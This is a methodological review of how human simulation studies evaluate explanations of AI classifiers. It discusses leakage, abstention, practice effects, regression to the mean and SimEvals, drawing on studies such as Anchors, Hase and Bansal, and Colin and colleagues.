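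Before the correction, one model's explanations let the simulator predict 92.3% of its outputs on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, compared with 90.1% for explanations written by people. After the correction, the model's explanations had an LAS score of −1.3 and no detectable benefit, while the human-written explanations scored 14.7.

The researchers do not regard leakage as a fault in an explanation. They estimate that human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on these questions and about 97% of the time on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Good reasons usually point to a conclusion. If a rationale says that the classifier rejects anyone with two or more missed payments and that this applicant has three, a reader can infer the output without seeing the application, and also learns the rule. LAS still groups that rationale with one that only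 says "rejected", because both reveal the output.

LAS also does not remove the benefit of reading off answers. It limits leaking items to half the score, but an explanation that says only "rejected" still counts as a gain within that half. When nearly all items leak, the other half depends on only a few items. On a two-choice task, an explanation with no information would also count as leaking half the time by chance. Researchers who use LAS should report the gains for leaking and non-leaking items separately, with the number of items in each group.

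The published scores came from T5, a small and now very old language model. As a check, three of the researchers acted as the simulator on 600 items. They agreed with T5 about leakage on 78% of the items, and most disagreements were leaks that the researchers noticed and T5 missed. A human study can use the same procedure by randomly choosing, for each participant and item, whether to show the input, the explanation or both, and never showing anyone the same item twice.

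In a separate test, crowdworkers rated the quality of explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, so asking people which explanations they prefer won't prevent leakage.

### When participants may decline to answer

An Anchors rule also contains an output, such as "reject" for anyone with two or more missed payments. Applying the rule to a new applicant isn't leakage, because the participant must check whether it fits that applicant, and it describes how the classifier treats a whole group of people. It is harder to decide what to do about applicants the rule doesn't cover.

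Letting participants skip items favours narrow rules, because it leaves out the items on which those rules are useless. Suppose a rule covers 30 of 100 test items, and participants who use it get 27 of them right. If they may skip the rest, their accuracy is 90%. If they must answer everything and toss a coin for the other 70, they get 35 more right on average, and their accuracy falls to 62%. A broader explanation that people can apply to 80 items with 80% accuracy looks worse than the rule when they may skip the rest, but better when they must answer everything, because their accuracy is then 74%.

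In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) let participants in their user study decline to answer. The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They looked through ten of a model's predictions, then saw one explanation and later two, either Anchors rules or LIME weights. They predicted the model's output on ten new cases before and after each round of explanations. The instructions were to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Coverage is the share of cases they answered.

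The first two columns of figures below are the published results after one explanation, for a model that predicted income and another that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. The last column is a rough estimate of what accuracy would have been if participants had tossed a coin whenever they abstained.

| | Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases | Accuracy with coin tosses added |
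|---|---|---|---|
| Income: no explanation | 79.6% | 54.8% | 54% |
| Income: LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 66% |
| Income: Anchors | 43.1% | 100.0% | 72% |
| Rearrest: no explanation | 63.5% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Rearrest: LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 77% |
| Rearrest: Anchors | 24.6% | 97.8% | 62% |

If unanswered cases are counted as coin tosses, Anchors' lead over LIME on income shrinks from 32 points to about five. On rearrest, the two methods were level on answered cases, but after this adjustment Anchors does worse than no explanation. After a second explanation, the adjusted order reverses for both models, with LIME ahead on income (81% to 73%) and Anchors ahead on rearrest (71% to 64%). Such unstable results are unsurprising with 26 students. The adjustment is also too pessimistic, since people who aren't very confident can often still do better than chance.

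Ribeiro and colleagues had a good reason to let people abstain. They argue that people hardly understand a model if they often think they know what it will do and are wrong. For one photograph in their experiment with a visual question-answering model, a LIME explanation raised the share of questions that people felt able to answer from 39.8% to 71.5%, but their accuracy on those questions fell from 61.5% to 57.5%. With an Anchors rule, people answered 31.9% of the questions and got 93.0% of those right. A forced-choice test would have hidden the false confidence and given people no credit for recognising the limits of the rule.

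High accuracy can be nearly worthless when coverage is low. A rule that matches one applicant in every detail is always a valid anchor, but it applies to almost nobody else. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the problem and show a rule with nine conditions, including race, age band, marital status and occupation, for a man close to the income model's decision boundary. Hase and Bansal made participants answer every item so that the scores would not favour such narrow rules.

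Researchers should therefore always report coverage alongside accuracy on answered items. An earlier paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), already treated the two as separate properties of an explanation, with the effort it demands as a third. Researchers can also use both ways of asking in the same session, by letting participants mark an item "I don't know" and then requiring a guess anyway. This yields coverage, accuracy on the items people felt sure of, and accuracy on the full set.

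## Did participants improve because of the explanation or because of practice?

Hase and Bansal ran one of the most careful simulation studies of its time. They balanced the test items, made participants answer all of them, and withheld explanations for the items participants had to predict in the forward test. They measured each person's accuracy before and after that person saw explanations, and claimed that only the explanations could account for any improvement. But practice could also have contributed, because participants did everything twice and people often do better the second time.

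### The experiment

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The researchers excluded two who failed a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten of the remaining 29 came back for a second test with different data and a different type of explanation, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

One classifier labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the text data). The other used personal details such as education to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year (the tabular data). Each test used one of five explanation methods:

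- LIME, showing weights for five features;
- Anchors rules;
- prototypes, showing the most similar known case and the features behind the similarity;
- decision boundary explanations, showing a series of small edits that ends with the classifier changing its output;
- a composite of the other four.

The forward test had four phases:

1. The participant read 16 examples with their true labels and the classifier's outputs.
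2. She predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. She reread the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. She predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The counterfactual test had two rounds. In the first, each participant saw 16 or 32 inputs, each with its true label, the classifier's output and an altered version of the input, then predicted the classifier's output for the altered version. In the second, participants answered the same items again with explanations of the original outputs.

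The table shows accuracy before explanations and the change afterwards, in percentage points. The first two columns of figures group all responses by data type, and the last two group the same responses by test type. Bold marks statistically significant changes.

| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
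| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchors | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Hase and Bansal reported that LIME raised accuracy on the tabular data to 81.99% and that prototypes raised it in the counterfactual test to 72.66%. Both estimated gains are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2 to 20 points for LIME and about 1 to 18 for prototypes. With 20 estimates in the table, about one would probably look significant even if no explanation had any effect. The other 18 changes could be due to chance, but their intervals are also wide, so they don't show that the explanations were useless.

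Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed them why the classifier "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly. On text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for tabular data was almost the same. Composite explanations got some of the highest ratings without clearly helping participants. On tabular data, prototypes got the lowest average rating but had the largest overall gain in the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they have not ruled out a link between ratings and accuracy. Practice between rounds can't distort this comparison, because it uses only second-round answers.

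### What else changed between the rounds

Hase and Bansal write that any improvement in the second round of the forward test is "attributable only to the addition of explanations", but participants had also read the examples twice, and the second time they knew what the test was like. Like the people who reread loan applications in the earlier example, they could have noticed a pattern in the outputs without using the explanations.

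The counterfactual test gives participants no examples to reread, but they can still learn from its items, because each one shows the classifier's output for an original input. A participant has seen only one output when she predicts the first altered review in round one, but as many as 32 by the time she returns to that review in round two. On one altered review, three of six answers were right before people saw LIME or prototype explanations, and five of six were right afterwards. Seeing the review a second time could easily account for a change that small.

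Averaged over the five methods, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points in the forward test, so either rereading the examples helped little or something else, such as tiredness or misleading explanations, cancelled the benefit. In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose with all five methods, by an average of 6.1 points. A practice effect common to all the groups would produce that pattern, but so would explanations that help mainly when people can see them beside the input, which is how Hase and Bansal tentatively explain the success of prototypes. If practice produced the entire average gain, prototypes added about 3.5 points instead of 9.5. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that the five methods had no effect on average.

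Practice is less of a problem for comparisons between methods, because every group repeated the same rounds. On tabular data, the LIME group gained about 11 points more than the composite group, even though the composite display included LIME. Practice alone cannot explain that difference, but chance can, since each combination of method and data had only about four tests and the margin of error on the difference is roughly 14 points.

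Colin and colleagues also object that every participant saw the examples first without explanations and then with them, which they say could heavily bias the results. In their own experiments, each participant saw only one condition.

They also criticise Hase and Bansal for showing participants the true labels, which they think serve no purpose and can bias people. This objection is weaker because the labels were present in both rounds and so cannot explain a change between them. Labels can still teach participants about the classifier's mistakes without any explanation, such as when they show that it underestimated a nurse's income. This raises the baseline and leaves less room for improvement. Labels may also encourage participants to think about what nurses earn instead of what the classifier outputs. But some real users do find out the true answers, as a bank does when it learns which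 borrowers repaid. Researchers should show labels if the intended users would have them.

### What matching people and items gains

Testing the same people twice removes much of the variation between them, so a study needs far fewer participants.

*Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) provides figures for estimating how many fewer participants a study needs when it tests the same people twice. The study reused the four phases of the forward test and repeated the claim that only the explanations could account for any gain. Its 241 participants, all from one university, predicted whether a classifier would accept a review as being about chocolate bars. One group of 78 saw explanations based on words common in such reviews. The standard deviation was about 13 points for their scores in each round and for the changes in individual scores, so the standard error of the average change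 was about 1.4 points. Measuring a difference that precisely with two separate groups would require about 174 people in each, or 348 people instead of 78.

Using the same test items in both rounds also removes the risk that one set is easier. Hase and Bansal went further and gave the same items to everyone who worked with the same type of data, so no explanation method was tested on easier ones. But people may remember their earlier answers, and if they repeat them to be consistent, their scores won't show what they have learned since.

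### Regression to the mean

Because scores depend partly on luck, people who score unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next, whatever happens in between. Unusually high scores tend to fall for the same reason. This is called regression to the mean, and it affects small groups as well as individuals. Suppose four people who would average 70% in the long run each predict 32 outputs. About one time in six, their group average will fall below 66% by chance. Their expected score on the next test is still 70%, so they would seem to improve by at least four points on average.

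For each type of data and each type of test, Hase and Bansal checked whether the group with the largest gain had simply started low. All of these groups started above the overall average except one, which started within 1.15 points of it, so they were not just recovering from a bad start. Hase and Bansal also estimated starting accuracy with a statistical model that pulls unusually low group scores towards the overall average, which reduces any gain that comes from a low start.

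A rise in a group's average score is good evidence against regression to the mean if the researchers did not select participants by score, but it does little to rule out practice. Regression raises low scores and lowers high ones, so it hardly changes the average of such a group. Practice can raise everyone's score, even for participants who started well.

The chocolate-bar study illustrates the difference. Besides the explanations based on common words, it tested SHAP, an attribution method, and explanations written by GPT-3, a language model that is now very old:

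| Explanation | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 76.2% | 72.8% | −3.4 |
| SHAP | 72.4% | 71.9% | −0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 69.7% | 70.1% | +0.4 |

Participants saw no explanations in the first round, and the researchers had assigned them to groups at random, so the starting differences were presumably luck. The group that started highest fell the most, the group that started lowest rose slightly, and the gap between them shrank from 6.5 points to 2.7. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern. Someone who looked only at the changes might conclude that explanations based on common words are harmful.

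The average score across all three groups fell by about a point in the second round, so repeating the task does not automatically raise scores. Practice may not have helped, or tiredness or poor explanations may have cancelled its benefit. We can't tell which, because the study had no group that repeated the task without explanations.

### Adding a group that only repeats the task

The most direct remedy is a group that goes through all the same phases but never sees an explanation. For example, suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to two groups and gets these results:

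| | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads the examples with explanations | 63% | 72% | +9 |
| Rereads the examples without explanations | 63% | 69% | +6 |

The explanations added only three of the nine points. A study with only the first group would have reported three times the real benefit. A before-and-after comparison can also understate the benefit. If people in the repetition group had grown tired and fallen to 60%, the explanations would have added 12 points, but the first group's scores would still have shown a gain of nine.

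A repetition group makes the estimate less biased but less precise, because it adds the random variation of a second group. If individual changes vary as much as they did in the chocolate-bar study, the three-point difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points with 40 people in each group. A researcher would need about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

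People may also pay less attention when they reread examples with nothing new added. A third group could reread them with a control explanation, to test whether seeing something new is enough to raise scores.

### Using separate groups or varying the order

Researchers can avoid repetition altogether by testing each person in only one condition, either with explanations or without. This takes more people, but sessions can be short. Colin and colleagues had about 30 people per condition in each of their three scenarios, and the task took five to eight minutes. Testing one explanation method in one scenario cost about $50. They also point out that researchers can test a new method later and compare it with the old results without repeating the whole experiment. That works as long as the new participants are similar to the old ones.

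When participants are scarce, as doctors or loan officers would be, both groups can take a test before the explanations appear, so that the researcher can adjust the final scores for initial differences. First-round and second-round scores in the chocolate-bar study had a correlation of about 0.55, judging by the published standard deviations. At that correlation, the adjustment would reduce the number of participants needed by about 30%, compared with giving both groups only the final test.

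Another option is counterbalancing, where everyone goes through both conditions but half see the explanations first. Practice and tiredness then affect both conditions equally. The problem is carry-over, since participants who see the explanations first can't forget them before the round without explanations.

Suppose again that practice adds six points and explanations add three to a starting accuracy of 63%. People who see explanations in the second round go from 63% to 72%, a gain of nine. People who see them in the first round start at 66%. If they forget everything they learned from the explanations, practice takes them to 69%, a gain of three. Half the difference between the two gains is three points, which is the true effect of the explanations. But if they remember everything, they reach 72%, a gain of six, and half the difference is only 1.5 points.

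Counterbalancing can therefore underestimate the effect of explanations by as much as half, and the underestimate is largest for explanations that teach something lasting. Comparing only the first rounds (66% and 63%) avoids this error, but it discards half the data and turns the study into a comparison of separate groups.

Changing the model between conditions reduces carry-over because people can't reuse what they learned about one model, but they can still get better at reading heatmaps or taking the test. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested how well people understood four types of explanation, each with a different model, disease to diagnose and patient. The researchers randomised the order and checked that scores did not rise as people went through the survey. Some models are easier to predict than others, so each model should appear equally often with and without explanations.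 *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), which studied explanations of recommendations, similarly used 16 schedules to spread its comprehension questions evenly over four conditions.

Researchers can also measure carry-over directly. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), people debugged a simulated image model in two sessions. The model's accuracy in the first session differed between groups, but the second session was identical for everyone, so any carry-over would appear as a difference between groups in the second. A simulation study could give explanations to only half the participants in the first session and to nobody in the second. The difference between the groups in the second session would show how much people had retained.

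### Feedback, tiredness and memory

Feedback can teach people far more than an explanation does. In the visual question-answering study, feedback raised accuracy by 13 and 30 points on the two tasks, while explanations had no detectable effect. The groups should therefore get equal amounts of feedback. It is also safest to give feedback during training but not during the test, as Baer and colleagues did. Feedback on test items turns the test into more training, and if the same items return in a second round, people can remember the answers.

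In a before-and-after study, the condition with explanations always comes last, so tiredness lowers its scores. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants left before finishing, so the researchers counted only items that a person had answered in both rounds. This keeps the comparison fair between items, but it doesn't correct for people becoming less careful as the session goes on. A repetition group would correct for that, as long as its session was equally long and demanding.

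Memory can hide the benefit of an explanation even when practice and tiredness are equal. In the forward test, participants had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples. With LIME, those examples could come with up to 80 feature weights. A participant might understand every display while reading it but forget most of them by the time of the test.

Colin and colleagues reduced this burden by letting participants look back at the five most recent training examples during each test. To check attention, they also included one of the training images in the test and excluded anyone who got it wrong, since its answer was still on the page.

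Letting participants look back at earlier examples changes what the study measures, because they may do well by copying the output of the most similar one without working out a general rule. The no-explanation group can do this too, so looking back doesn't necessarily favour explanations, but it may raise the baseline. Whether to allow it should depend on how people will use the explanations. A loan officer who keeps a file of explained decisions doesn't need to memorise them, but a driver who has to anticipate what a car's software will do has no time to look anything up.

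For people who must rely on memory, an explanation that is easy to remember is a better one. *Incremental XAI* (2024) designs explanations for this purpose. In its main example, the explanation of a model that estimates house prices gives one set of weights for typical houses, such as $95,000 per thousand square feet of living area. For larger houses, it adds only the changes to those weights, such as another $120,000 per thousand square feet. LIME instead fits new weights around each house, so the weights may differ from one house to the next. A forward test that let people look back would miss part of the advantage of more memorable explanations.

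### Why a learning curve shows more than one score

An explanation may help people learn faster without helping them learn more. Here is an invented example in which two separate groups study a model's outputs and take short tests along the way:

| Examples studied | Without explanations | With explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| 10 | 62% | 71% | 9 points |
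| 20 | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| 40 | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

Testing people only after five examples would show a ten-point gain from the explanations, but testing them only after 40 would show no gain. The explanations roughly halved the number of examples people needed to reach 70%. This is valuable to an auditor with one afternoon to study the model, but much less so to someone who will work with it for years.

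*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) used a game to track learning in this way. Players fed a pack of aliens by choosing leaves from five plants, and a model determined how much the pack grew or shrank. All players regularly saw a summary of their choices and the results. One group also saw counterfactual explanations, showing choices that would have worked better. Players tried to get a good output from the model rather than predict it, so this was not a simulation study, but the same reasoning about learning applies.

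In the first experiment, growth depended on a combination of three plants. By the last of the 12 rounds, no player without explanations had got their pack above the minimum size. Players with explanations improved, but the difference between the groups became statistically significant only in round nine. The second experiment used a simpler rule with two plants. Players without explanations also improved, though more slowly, and the difference was significant from round five. A researcher who stopped either experiment after round four would have found no clear benefit from the explanations.

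Players then had to say which plants mattered. Those who had seen explanations did better with the harder rule, but the two groups scored about the same with the simpler one. This could mean the explanations only helped players learn sooner. The score may also have been too crude to show a difference. All the players with explanations recognised the importance of one key plant, compared with 57% of those without.

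The pack sizes are running totals, so we can't use them to settle this. A player who works out the rule three rounds late will end with a smaller pack, even if her choices are by then as good as everyone else's. Cumulative accuracy has the same problem because it includes people's early guesses. The training curves of Baer and colleagues, in which only the group with fully correct heatmaps rose clearly above chance, are also cumulative. Researchers should score each stage separately to find out what people know at that point.

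Both groups in the alien game also made decisions faster over time, including the players who never improved at the harder task. Speed is therefore poor evidence that people have understood a model, because they may just have got used to the buttons.

The timing of the test can also change which explanations seem to work. *For Better or Worse* (2023) used the same game to compare explanations that showed better choices, worse choices or a mixture. Players who saw better choices outperformed those without explanations from round four, while players who saw a mixture did so only in the last five rounds. A shorter experiment would have shown a benefit only for the explanations with better choices.

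Colin and colleagues tested people after each of three training sessions. On photographs of leaves, accuracy without explanations rose from 70.1% to 78.6%, while accuracy with Grad-CAM heatmaps stayed between 81.9% and 83.5%. The gap shrank from about 12 points to four, which would be expected if the heatmaps mainly helped people learn sooner. However, each test had only seven new images, so some of the shrinkage may be due to chance.

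Colin and colleagues also combine the three sessions into a single score, the area under the curve of accuracy relative to the baseline. This score can hide the difference between an early benefit and a lasting one. If one explanation has ratios of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 over three sessions, and another has 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, their areas are equal, even though the first no longer helps by the last session, when the second helps most. They also publish the accuracy for each session, so readers can tell such cases apart.

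## Does an explanation that helps with one task help with another?

Most participants in simulation studies only have to predict a model's output. Outside a study, people usually want explanations for other reasons. An auditor might want to know whether a loan classifier relies on postcodes, an engineer whether faulty training data has made it less accurate, and a loan officer whether an applicant will repay. An attribution that helps one of them may be useless to the others.

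### Starting from the question

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, set out what it takes to ground a study in a use case. The researcher fixes the question that participants must answer, the correct answer to it, and the information that participants receive. She then measures whether people answer more accurately when that information includes an explanation. The loan classifier could be the subject of several such studies:

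| Participant | Question | Source of the correct answer | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Would a different postcode change this decision? | Running the classifier again with another postcode | One application, the output and its explanation |
| Engineer | Did somebody corrupt the training data? | The researcher's record of which datasets she corrupted | Outputs and explanations for many applicants |
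| Loan officer | Will this applicant repay? | The applicant's later payments | One application, the output and its explanation |

Suppose an attribution shows that the classifier rejected a loan applicant mainly because of his postcode. The auditor has most of her answer. The loan officer has a reason to distrust the output, but she still doesn't know whether he will repay. The engineer can't learn much from a single applicant.

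Forward simulation fits the same scheme. The question is what the model will output, and the correct answer is its actual output. But a good result on that question doesn't guarantee one on the others, because they may require different information.

### Six kinds of heatmap in three scenarios

Colin and colleagues built their experiments around three purposes that an explanation might serve:

- **Detecting a bias.** The classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
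- **Learning an expert's strategy.** The classifier told apart two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes, so people had to notice finer features such as veins and edges.
- **Understanding failures.** The classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

They collected data from 1,150 online workers and analysed the data from 723, roughly 240 per scenario. They excluded the rest for failing a practice session, a quiz on the instructions or an attention check. The practice session tested whether people could use heatmaps to work out a simple rule, so the results come from people who had shown they could read heatmaps.

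Each person took part in one scenario and one condition, which avoids the practice effects that Colin and colleagues criticise in before-and-after studies. There were eight conditions: six attribution methods, no explanation, and a control explanation that mapped what stands out to the eye. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. The heatmaps appeared only on the images they studied.

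The Utility score is accuracy with explanations divided by accuracy without them. Colin and colleagues calculate it after each of three sessions, when people have studied 5, 10 and 15 images. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on the huskies and wolves, accuracy was 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%, against 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% without explanations, which gives ratios of about 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. The overall Utility score is defined as the area under the curve of these ratios, but the published figures are close to a plain average of the three, which is 1.34 here.

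Bold marks methods that did significantly better than no explanation:

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control explanation | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
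| Occlusion (covering patches of the image) | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was the best method on the huskies and wolves, but its score on the foxes was the lowest in the table. Plain gradients tied for last among the six methods on the huskies and wolves but tied for first on the leaves. SmoothGrad was the only method that clearly helped in two scenarios, and no method helped with the foxes. A researcher who tested only one scenario could therefore have recommended Grad-CAM, recommended plain gradients or dismissed heatmaps altogether.

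The gap between 1.34 and 1.13 exaggerates how much less the heatmaps helped with leaves, because people who saw no explanations already averaged 75.2% on the leaves, compared with 61.6% on the huskies and wolves. Even an explanation that led people to make every prediction about the leaves correctly would have scored only 1.33. Grad-CAM achieved about 54% of the possible improvement on the huskies and wolves, and SmoothGrad achieved about 40% on the leaves.

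### Did the control explanation do harm?

Colin and colleagues say that the control heatmaps made people worse at predicting the classifier, and suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their results give this little support. The control group did worse than the group without explanations in two scenarios (0.95 and 0.94, with average accuracy 3.0 and 3.8 percentage points lower) and better in the third (1.02, with average accuracy 1.6 points higher).

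All three differences could easily be due to chance. Each group had about 30 people, who each made 21 test predictions. Even if everyone were equally able, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of more than two percentage points. With the foxes, the control group was slightly ahead in the first session and fell well behind only in the third.

The control group still helps to show that people did better because of the heatmaps' content, not merely because they had a heatmap to look at. People with Grad-CAM heatmaps beat the control group by 24 points on the huskies and wolves, and people with SmoothGrad beat it by eight points on the leaves.

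A control explanation that gives no information about the model can also bias people's predictions. A map of what stands out in a photograph of a husky probably highlights the dog, but this classifier relied on the background. If the control heatmaps lowered accuracy there, it may be because they drew people's attention to the wrong part of the picture.

### What else differed between the scenarios

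Participants predicted the classifier's output in all three scenarios, although Colin and colleagues describe the scenarios as different uses of explanations. Nobody had to say whether the husky classifier was biased or why the fox classifier failed. An earlier study with huskies and wolves had asked people whether they trusted the model, and Colin and colleagues deliberately replaced that question with the prediction task.

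Predicting the classifier's output is a reasonable test of whether someone has detected its bias here. The classifier mislabelled half of the husky and wolf images, so someone who only recognised the animals would score 50%. Someone who scores 84% has probably noticed that snow goes with one of the outputs. But they may not have thought of this as a fault, and participants weren't asked whether they did.

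Several other things changed along with the stated purpose:

- The images differed. Most people have seen huskies and wolves, but few can name plant families from their leaves.
- The classifiers differed, and so did the features they relied on.
- Colin and colleagues balanced the classifier's errors for the huskies, wolves and foxes but not for the leaves, because they didn't expect participants to know any botany.

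The missing balance matters because people can learn some botany during the study. If the leaf classifier was usually right, some of the gain on the leaves may come from people getting better at identifying leaves themselves.

Colin and colleagues think the methods' ranking changes because of the images, not the purpose. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps suit a classifier that relies on a large patch of snow, while the fine, speckled heatmaps from plain gradients suit one that relies on veins and leaf edges. If they are right, an auditor looking for a bias that involves leaf veins should choose the method that did best on leaves, even though her purpose is to detect a bias.

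They also considered three reasons why heatmaps failed on the foxes. The first was that the heatmaps were less faithful there. They measured faithfulness by removing the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest and recording how far the model's score fell, but found no pattern that could account for the failure. If anything, more faithful methods tended to be slightly less useful. The second was complexity, but the fox heatmaps were not unusually complex. They favour the third explanation, that a heatmap shows which part of the image influenced the classifier but not which feature of that part mattered. If the highlight falls on the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know which shape of ear counts as a kit fox.

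Colin and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how similar the highlighted patches of the two classes looked. The six methods scored between 0.378 and 0.410 on the foxes and mostly lower elsewhere. They suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above some level of similarity. But integrated gradients scored 0.411 on the leaves, higher than any method on the foxes, and it was one of the three methods that significantly helped people with the leaves. Similar patches may make a heatmap harder to use, but they can't be the whole reason heatmaps failed on the foxes.

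An experiment could isolate the effect of the task by keeping the classifier, images and heatmaps the same and randomly assigning some people to predict the classifier's output and others to say which part of the image it relies on. Colin and colleagues instead kept the question the same and changed nearly everything else. Their results are good evidence that the benefit of a heatmap doesn't carry over from one classifier and set of images to another, but they don't show whether it carries over to a different question.

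The subject matter can also affect how much prose explanations help. Poché and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Limpijankit and colleagues that extended counterfactual simulation to longer generated texts. In that study, explanations helped more on tasks that depend on skill than on those that depend on knowledge.

### Training an algorithm to take the test first

Testing every explanation on every question would take many participants. Chen and colleagues propose screening explanations first with simulated evaluations, or SimEvals. The researcher trains an algorithm to answer the study's question from the same information participants would see. If the algorithm does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation is a poor candidate for a human study.

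For the loan classifier, the researcher turns each application's two features and their two LIME weights into a list of four numbers. She pairs each list with the correct answer to her question, trains a small neural network on some of these pairs and tests it on the rest. She then trains another network on the two features alone. If the network with the weights scores 95% and the one without them scores 80%, the weights contain information that helps answer the question.

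Unlike language models used as stand-ins for people, these small networks start with no knowledge of the task. They learn only from their training examples, which correspond to the practice rounds of a human study.

Chen and colleagues tried SimEvals on three questions. The first was forward simulation, where they compared their networks with Hase and Bansal's participants. They ran their own human studies for the other two, each with 80 online workers, 20 per condition. The workers practised on 15 items with feedback, then answered another 15 without it.

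#### Would a longer table cost more?

In the second use case, participants saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, and had to say whether its price would rise if it were longer. Each item had its own pricing model, so both the networks and the participants had to learn how to interpret the importance scores and could not succeed just by learning how a single model set prices.

The participants saw scores from LIME, SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. These scores measure different things. LIME approximates the model with a straight line near the item, so the sign of a feature's weight shows whether the predicted price rises or falls as that feature increases. SHAP takes the difference between the item's predicted price and the average prediction and divides it among the features.

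Suppose length affects price through the term −(length − 12)², and lengths are spread evenly between 7 and 17. This term averages about −8.3. For an item of length 13 it is −1, so SHAP gives length a score of about +7.3. That score accurately compares the item's length with the average, but it doesn't show how the price would change if the item were longer. At length 14 the term falls to −4, so the price drops. LIME's weight would be about −2, which has the right sign. A GAM's scores have the same problem as SHAP's, because they report the height of the curve and not its slope.

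#### Is there a bug in the data?

In the third use case, participants judged whether an AI system that predicts income had a bug. To create the bug, the researchers replaced the ages of some high earners in the training data with the average age, 38. A network given one person at a time could hardly detect this, even with SHAP scores (63% accuracy), but a network given 100 people at a time could (99.8%). The researchers therefore showed participants plots of the SHAP scores for 1,000 people. SimEvals were useful here because a human study that showed one explanation at a time would probably have failed for lack of information.

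The table gives accuracy on both questions. The networks had 1,000 training examples for the furniture question and received 1,000 people at a time as input for the bug question.

| | Furniture: people | Furniture: network | Bug: people | Bug: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48.6% | 60.3% | 40.7% | 67.3% |
| LIME | 69.4% | 99.7% | 48.0% | 75.9% |
| SHAP | 41.4% | 64.9% | 67.4% | 100% |
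| GAM | 45.7% | 63.5% | 64.4% | 100% |

LIME helped people with the furniture question, while SHAP and GAM didn't. On the bug question, people did significantly better with SHAP or GAM than with LIME. SimEvals correctly identified the helpful explanations for both questions.

This reversal is better evidence than the contrast between huskies and foxes that the question matters. The data, models and displays changed here too, but at least for the furniture there is a clear reason why one method should succeed and the others fail.

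The size of the gains is less certain. In the bug study, people who saw only the predictions scored 40.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. People with SHAP therefore scored 27 points higher than people without explanations, but only 17 points higher than expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues say that people with SHAP did no better than guessing on the furniture question. The published margin of error puts that group's average between about 35% and 48%, so the group may have done slightly worse than guessing.

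#### The comparison with Hase and Bansal

The match between the networks and human participants is less convincing for forward simulation. With 16 training examples, the networks scored 94.2% with LIME, 89.2% with Anchors and 82.3% with no explanation. Hase and Bansal's participants' scores on the tabular data followed the same order, at 82.0%, 75.8% and 70.7%.

However, the LIME displays included LIME's own estimate of the classifier's output. When Chen and colleagues gave the networks only the LIME weights, accuracy with 16 training examples fell to 86.3%, below that for Anchors. Accuracy was also lower for LIME than for Anchors with 32 and 100 examples, and higher only with 1,000. Much of LIME's lead in the simulation therefore came from this leaked estimate.

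People had less opportunity to benefit in this way, because Hase and Bansal withheld explanations of the test items in their forward test, while the networks received an explanation for every test item. Hase and Bansal's figures for tabular data also combine forward and counterfactual tests. The methods therefore ranked alike for networks and people even though the tasks differed, and the margins of error on the human scores are too wide to establish that LIME beat Anchors.

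### Information that people cannot use

A high SimEval score shows that the information is present, but people may not be able to use it. With LIME weights, the networks answered the furniture question almost perfectly, while people averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 28 points. Chen and colleagues believe that many participants learned how to use the weights but others never did.

An algorithm can also exploit information that no person would notice. Suppose an explanation method shifted the third decimal place of a LIME weight whenever the classifier rejected an applicant. A network could learn this code and predict every output, but a loan officer would see only an ordinary bar chart. The network could also predict every output if the explanation simply stated it. SimEvals don't check whether an explanation is faithful, so Chen and colleagues advise researchers to test separately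 for faithfulness and for whether the explanation stays the same when the method runs again. They also warn that networks may benefit from complex explanations that would overwhelm people.

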